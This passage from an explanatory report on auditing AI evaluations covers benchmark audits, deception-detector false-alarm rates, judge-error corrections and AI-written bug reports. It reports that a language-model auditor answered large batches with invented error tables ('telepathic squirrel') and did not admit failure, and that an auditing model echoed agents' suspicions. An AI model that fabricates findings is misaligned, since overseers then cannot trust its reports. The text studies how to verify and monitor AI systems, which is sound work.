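A similar problem affected an audit of MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, October 2026) describes software that uses the saved answers of vision-language models, which take both images and text, to look for broken questions. One of its checks flags a question when all the models' readable answers agree on an option that differs from the answer key, because the key may be wrong.

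An early version of the software flagged only 12 such questions because a bug copied the key's answers into the models' recorded answers, which erased most of the disagreements the software was meant to detect. Fixing the bug raised the count to 134, or 8.9% of the benchmark. The first count would have suggested that the answer key was nearly free of errors. The corrected rate is of the same order as the error rate from a separate study that collected new human labels.

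Degtiarev and colleagues also tested their audit for the same five kinds of fault that Li and colleagues describe. For example, part of the audit compares the models' accuracy with and without the images. To check that the software had removed the images, the researchers read the models' answers, and some mentioned that there was no image. To check how answers were extracted, they replaced the language model that read them with exact matching of option letters. This moved 122 questions to a different category, all because one model often answered in prose. No category's share of the questions changed by more than 2.1 percentage points.

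They also compared their main finding with chance. On 20.2% of the questions, the three models were exactly as accurate without the image as with it, which suggests that the image wasn't needed. But after they shuffled the no-image results among the questions, the accuracies still matched on 17.0% of them on average, so most of the apparent problem was a coincidence like those described in the previous section.

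The audit didn't work on HallusionBench, a benchmark of yes/no questions. The researchers ranked the questions by how much the image helped and compared that ranking with the benchmark's labels for which questions need an image. The AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. A tool validated on one question format may not work on another.

### Auditors that invent findings

A language model used as an auditor can also report faults that don't exist. For *When Auditors Fabricate* (September 2026), Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "fragile" for "robust") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of them.

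| Test | Papers | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Small batches (3 and 7 papers) | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Large batches (8 papers each) | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

On the large batches, the model returned complete tables of errors, with page numbers and explanations, instead of reporting that it had failed. The tables included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers. The model had invented them in the style of the planted phrases, so they looked like what the researchers had asked for.

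Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to batch size, but in their results the model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and one more paper per batch seems unlikely to cause the collapse. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address. If it couldn't open some of them, it may have made up the findings instead of reporting the problem. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations, and they tested only one model, once per condition.

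Whatever causes these inventions, a program can catch them. Each finding is supposed to quote a specific document, so the program can search that document for the quoted words and reject the finding if they aren't there. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a working version of this rule, applied by ordinary code that a model can't override. The code keeps a quotation only if it appears as one unbroken passage in the cited text, ignoring differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes. The quotation must also have at least two words and eight characters, which stops a model from citing a single common word.

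The search can't recover the 140 errors that the model missed on the large batches or show that a real quotation contains an error. In one paper, the model reported six errors, none of them planted, and nobody checked whether they were mistakes in the original text.

### Where can the checking stop?

If an audit needs checking, so does the check on the audit, and there is no obvious last step. Adding more language models doesn't solve this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns of "meta-evaluation drift", in which models that evaluate one another come to agree more with each other and less with human judgement. If they all rate fluent answers above accurate ones, each added model can reinforce the mistake.

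In practice, an auditor can stop checking when a claim comes down to a question a person can settle directly, such as whether a phrase appears on a page. For other claims, the auditor has to rely on evidence that the method works, and three kinds of evidence are common.

**Planted failures** show whether a check finds known faults. If Degtiarev and colleagues had deliberately put wrong answers into the MMStar key, they would have seen that their early software missed most of them. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) studied a system that answers questions about a database and withholds answers it considers unreliable. Its rule-based checks caught every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and its language-model checks caught 70% to 90%. Yet the system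 withheld only 43.7% of the answers that were really wrong, along with 35.7% of the correct ones. Many real errors don't break any rule. For example, the system may write a valid query, with correct arithmetic, that answers a slightly different question.

**Deterministic checks** follow fixed rules that anyone can inspect, and they give the same result every time. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software and prove that it meets a specification, uses a particularly strict check. It accepts a complaint that a task is broken only with a machine-checked proof, for example that no program could satisfy the specification. This prevents an agent from excusing its own failure with a plausible argument. However, no such proof would reveal a specification that is consistent but describes the wrong behavior.

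A fixed rule can also test a weaker condition than the claim requires. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) checked numbers in papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

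Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the text around a number with the label on the result. It certified 85 claims, only about a quarter of the total, and human readers agreed with 78 of them. Readers judged that most of the other claims could also be traced to the right source, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have created more false alarms than it caught errors. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) divides the work between code, which compares exact claims with the stored value, and a separate model, which sees only the claim and the cited source. Claims that need interpretation go to the model, so checking them still depends on a model's judgement.

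Using several methods helps if they fail in different ways. If two checks each miss 10% of faults independently, together they miss 1%. If the second misses half of the faults the first missed, together they miss 5%. Language models often share errors, as the judges of attacks did. In the MMStar audit, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% after shuffling. Even a unanimous vote against the answer key is therefore only a reason for a person to check.

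People and models seem to miss different problems, so it helps to have both check. On BIXBench, the experts missed two dropped samples that all five auditing models flagged. Tu and colleagues suggest that experts overlook such steps because they know the reason for them and forget that the instructions don't give it. The experts also told agents to give one answer as a decimal, although the grader already accepted percentages.

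A second check loses its independence if it starts from the first one's conclusion. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step and filed a report. An auditing model read the reports to identify where a fault had entered, but it mostly repeated the agents' conclusions. In 7,996 fault-free runs where no agent raised an alarm, the auditor never blamed anyone. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% or 63% of runs, depending on which model the agents used.

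Arslan then deleted the clause in each report that named the suspected step, and left the observations in place. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4% to 45% in cases where none of the agents (based on GPT-4.1 Mini) had named the right step, but fell from 71% to 56% where at least one had. Removing the clause therefore helps only if the first check is wrong often enough, which an auditor can estimate from cases with known answers. When given the original documents instead of the reports, the auditor was right 60% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second, which was better than with either version of the reports.

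Wang and colleagues give most weight to evidence from people who never saw the auditor's findings. When a benchmark's maintainers repair a task, or a company stops using the benchmark, they are acting on a fault that matters to them, and the tool under test can't have influenced their decision. This is good evidence that the fault is real, but it exists only for faults that somebody has already noticed.

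## How many alarms will be false, and what does it cost to chase them?

Checking alarms carefully takes time, so anyone who runs a detector at scale needs to know roughly how many of its alarms will be false. Suppose a developer searches one million responses for deception, and 100 of them are deceptive. The detector catches 95% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, rates close to those first reported for deception probes. It raises 95 genuine alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900). Its precision is 95 / 10,094, or 0.94%, so more than 99% of the alarms are false.

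To get a general formula, let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of genuine failures that the detector flags) and f the false-alarm rate. Genuine alarms make up d × b of all cases and false alarms make up f × (1 − b), so

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

This table applies the same detector to models that deceive more or less often:

| Share of responses that are deceptive | Genuine alarms per million responses | False alarms per million responses | Precision |
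|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples, as in the first row. A detector with 99% precision on such a test can have precision below 1% in ordinary use.

Catching more deceptive responses would barely improve the detector's precision. Even if it caught all 100, precision would be only 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would instead raise precision to 8.7%.

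### What a second check adds

Suppose the developer runs a second check on the 10,094 flagged responses, with the same error rates as the first check and independent errors. It flags about 90 of the 95 genuine alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so precision rises to 47%. A third independent check would raise it to 99%, with about 86 genuine alarms and one false one. However, each check misses some genuine failures, so the total missed rises from 5 to 10 with the second check and 14 with the third.

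The improvement depends heavily on the two checks making independent errors. If most of the first detector's false alarms come from fiction, and the second check also mistakes fiction for deception, it may repeat many of them. If it repeats half, about 5,000 false alarms remain and precision is only 1.8%. Even if it repeats 10%, precision is about 8%.

Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. The paper suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but its data can't show which ones are responsible.

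Leading models from different companies also share errors. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the error correlation between these models (0.42) was about the same as between versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors.

Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But weak models also make more mistakes. A majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models alone. A better second check would usually use different evidence, such as the payment log in the refund example, instead of having another model read the same transcript.

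### Correcting a measured failure rate

A developer who wants to know how often a model fails, and not which responses are failures, can correct for the judge's errors without checking every alarm. The starting point is the formula given earlier for an attack's reported success rate, which applies to any kind of failure:

measured rate = d × (true rate) + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

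true rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for a model's failure rate. It requires a judge that is better than guessing, meaning that d is larger than f.

If a judge flags 3% of all responses, catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of responses that aren't failures, the true failure rate is (3 − 2) / (90 − 2), or about 1.1%. About two-thirds of the judge's alarms are false.

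Unlike multiplying by precision, this formula also corrects for missed failures. Take the 8% success rate that Qwen2.5-7B reported in Gao's comparison of jailbreak judges. That judge caught about 17.4% of the successes and had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, so the formula gives (8.4 − 0.9) / (17.4 − 0.9), or about 45%, which matches the human labels. (It is bound to give the right answer here, because the error rates come from the same responses.)

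### Why the correction is unstable when failures are rare

The developer has to estimate the false-alarm rate from labelled examples, and a small mistake in it can change the answer completely. This table shows the corrected rate for two models, with a detection rate of 90%:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected rate if the judge flags 3% | Corrected rate if the judge flags 46% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 50.6% |
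| 2% | 1.1% | 50.0% |
| 3% | 0% | 49.4% |
| 4% | −1.2% | 48.8% |

A one-point mistake hardly matters for the model that fails about half the time, but it either doubles the other model's estimated failure rate or reduces it to zero. A larger mistake can make the estimate negative, which is impossible for a failure rate and means that the data are not enough to distinguish the true rate from zero.

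Mistakes of this size are easy to make. If people label 500 responses as failure-free and the judge flags 10 of them, the estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate would take about 19,000 failure-free responses.

The detection rate matters less here, since a rate of 80% instead of 90% would change the estimate only from 1.1% to 1.3%. But the detection rate is hard to measure, because a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain only about ten failures. Planted failures would provide more examples, but the rate measured on them would apply to natural failures only if both are equally hard to catch.

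The correction is also unstable if the judge is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, focuses on the denominator, d − f, which statisticians call Youden's J. A one-point error in the numerator moves the result by 1.1 points if J is 0.88, but by 10 points if J is 0.1.

Low values of J occur in practice. Fiedler had Mistral Large, a language model, judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions from a standard benchmark. J was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where the confidence interval included zero. Using the same correction for both models led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In one of Fiedler's simulations, sharing a correction between models gave worse results than not correcting.

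Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. It takes the failure rate that people find in a labelled sample and adjusts it by how much more or less often the judge flags responses overall than in that sample. Suppose people find failures in 1.2% of the sample, while the judge flags 2.8% of the sample and 3% of all responses. The estimate is then 1.2% plus up to 0.2 points, depending on how much weight the method gives the judge. Fiedler found that this method worked better with poor judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that it used the data more efficiently. But the method needs labelled responses from each model, and it can't compensate for a sample that contains hardly any failures.

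Whichever method researchers use, the error bars have to cover the uncertainty from both the limited number of test responses and the limited number of labelled ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives confidence intervals that include both. Fiedler recommends also reporting J for each model, with its own interval, so that readers can see whether the correction is trustworthy.

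Researchers who use a panel of judges shouldn't count each vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 comparisons and tested whether one system was better than another. The difference was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted votes separately, but in 52% when they counted each comparison once.

### What false alarms cost

The most obvious burden is reviewers' time. In OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks, engineers carried out at least 828 and 1,430 separate task reviews. The time each alarm takes has been measured in software analysis, which offers a comparison. Static analysis tools look for bugs in code without running it. Like neural network verifiers, they often over-approximate what a program can do, so they report some bugs that can't happen.

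Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 warnings from a tool at the Chinese technology company Tencent and found that 328 (76%) were false. Developers spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning. At that rate, reviewing the 10,094 alarms in the deception example would take about 1,700 to 3,400 hours, or 18 to 35 hours for each genuine failure. Ten full-time reviewers would need four to eight weeks, which would delay a release by the same amount if the AI developer waited for them to finish. Long agent transcripts could take much more time per alarm.

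Automated filters can reduce this cost. In the Tencent study, the best method combined a language model with further static analysis and removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings while keeping a high share of the real bugs. All the methods tested cost between a tenth of a cent and 12 cents per warning. These results are promising, but filtering was easier than it would be in the deception example, because nearly a quarter of the warnings were genuine.

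False alarms can also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. Many developers use judges' decisions to train models. If the developer in the example trained the model to avoid responses like the flagged ones, 99% of which were honest, the model might learn to avoid fiction. The number of alarms would then fall even if the model deceived people as often as before. Errors in a test can also mislead people outside the company, as when OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro and then withdrew the recommendation about five months later.

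People stop paying attention to a tool that is often wrong. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that developers lost confidence in an early tool partly because of its false positives. Google now shows a check's warnings during code review only if developers ignore fewer than 10% of them, and it switches off checks that get too many complaints. It allows no false positives from checks that stop a program from compiling.

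Google's 10% limit applies to the share of warnings that are false, so it requires a precision of about 90%. In the deception example, the detector would reach that only if it flagged no more than about one honest response in 95,000. Few safety teams could demand this of a detector for rare failures, so teams need some way to filter alarms before people see them.

### AI-written bug reports

Maintainers of open-source software have faced a similar problem since people began using AI to look for security flaws. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), written by the project's leader, reports that about 20% of the security reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were AI-generated junk, and only about 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people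 each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report, which adds up to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report and 30 to 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability.

Curl stopped paying rewards for reports in February 2026. By April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports were genuine vulnerabilities, although almost all reporters now used AI. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by May curl was receiving more than one a day (Stenberg, quoted in Willison 2026). Better reports also take longer to assess. In slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says each issue takes hours to days.

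Precision roughly tripled, but Stenberg and the other maintainers were still overwhelmed. They refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 and felt immediate relief. However, they couldn't dismiss the reports as noise. In October they announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, one serious enough that they brought the next release forward by a few weeks.

The share of false alarms depends on what counts as a failure. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) covers 45 findings from an AI scanner. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered another 36 to be ordinary bugs, so precision was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for bugs of any kind. Three of the other four findings weren't bugs. The fourth was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

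Maintainers of other projects report the same pressure. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which those on large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. One remedy is for whoever runs the scanner to check its findings. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This moves much of the work to the people who chose to run the tool, which gives them a reason to make it more precise.

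### When is an alarm worth checking?

An alarm is worth investigating if

(probability that it is genuine) × (loss averted) > (cost of checking).

Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and costs £20, and the alarm has a 1% chance of being genuine. The check is worthwhile if catching a genuine failure would avert a loss of more than £2,000. If the failure could leak a hospital's patient records at a cost of £1 million, the expected benefit of checking is £10,000, or 500 times the cost. If it would only annoy a customer, at a cost of £5, the expected benefit is 5p, so the check isn't worthwhile.

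The loss averted includes only harm that checking can still prevent. If a hundred alarms come from the same fault, confirming one may be enough to get it fixed, and the other 99 checks add little. In the deception example, reading about 320 randomly chosen alarms gives a 95% chance of finding at least one genuine failure. That would take 50 to 110 hours instead of thousands, but it might miss a second kind of failure.

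The rule also helps decide whether to use a filter. Having people read all 10,094 alarms would cost about £200,000. A second independent check leaves only 190 alarms, which would cost about £4,000 to read, but it also discards about five genuine failures. The filter is worth using only if missing one failure costs less than about £42,000, assuming that people recognise the failures they read and that the filter itself costs almost nothing.

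Both the probability and the loss are often guesses, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use the rule to justify investigating any alarm. Since no team has time to check every alarm, it makes more sense to rank them by expected benefit per hour of checking and start at the top.

### Dismissals need evidence too

In the deception example, a developer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time but would miss all 95 failures that the detector caught. Low precision is therefore a reason to doubt a typical alarm, but it can't show that any specific alarm is false.

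Developers also have an interest in calling failures artifacts, because a genuine failure may delay a launch or damage the company's reputation. People who report failures can have the opposite incentive. Curl had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities by July 2025, but Stenberg believed the chance of a reward also encouraged people to submit whatever an AI produced.

People can wrongly dismiss a warning even when they have nothing to gain by it. Google had a check that warned programmers when they passed too many arguments to a certain function. About once a week, somebody complained that the warning was a mistake, but it was correct every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to explain the problem more clearly.

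Google's definition of a false positive is risky to use in AI safety. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if developers take no action on it, even if the warning is correct. That is a good way to measure whether a tool is useful to developers, but if a safety team used it, developers could get a detector switched off by ignoring inconvenient alarms.

Tencent's procedure is a better example to follow. A developer who calls a warning false must record why, and a different reviewer then examines the code again. For an AI model, the developer should identify a specific fault in the test or the judge and show that fixing it makes the failure disappear.

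Statistical tests can also put the burden of proof on the developer. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes tests for whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit when the judge is imperfect. The tests assume the rate is at or above the limit until the developer has enough evidence to reject that assumption. With little data or a poor judge, the model usually fails to qualify, so a developer can't benefit from a weak evaluation.

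Somebody without a stake in the result should also reread a large random sample of the dismissed alarms. If a reader checked 300 of the 10,094 alarms in the deception example and found no genuine failures, 1% of the dismissed alarms, or about 100, could still be genuine failures.
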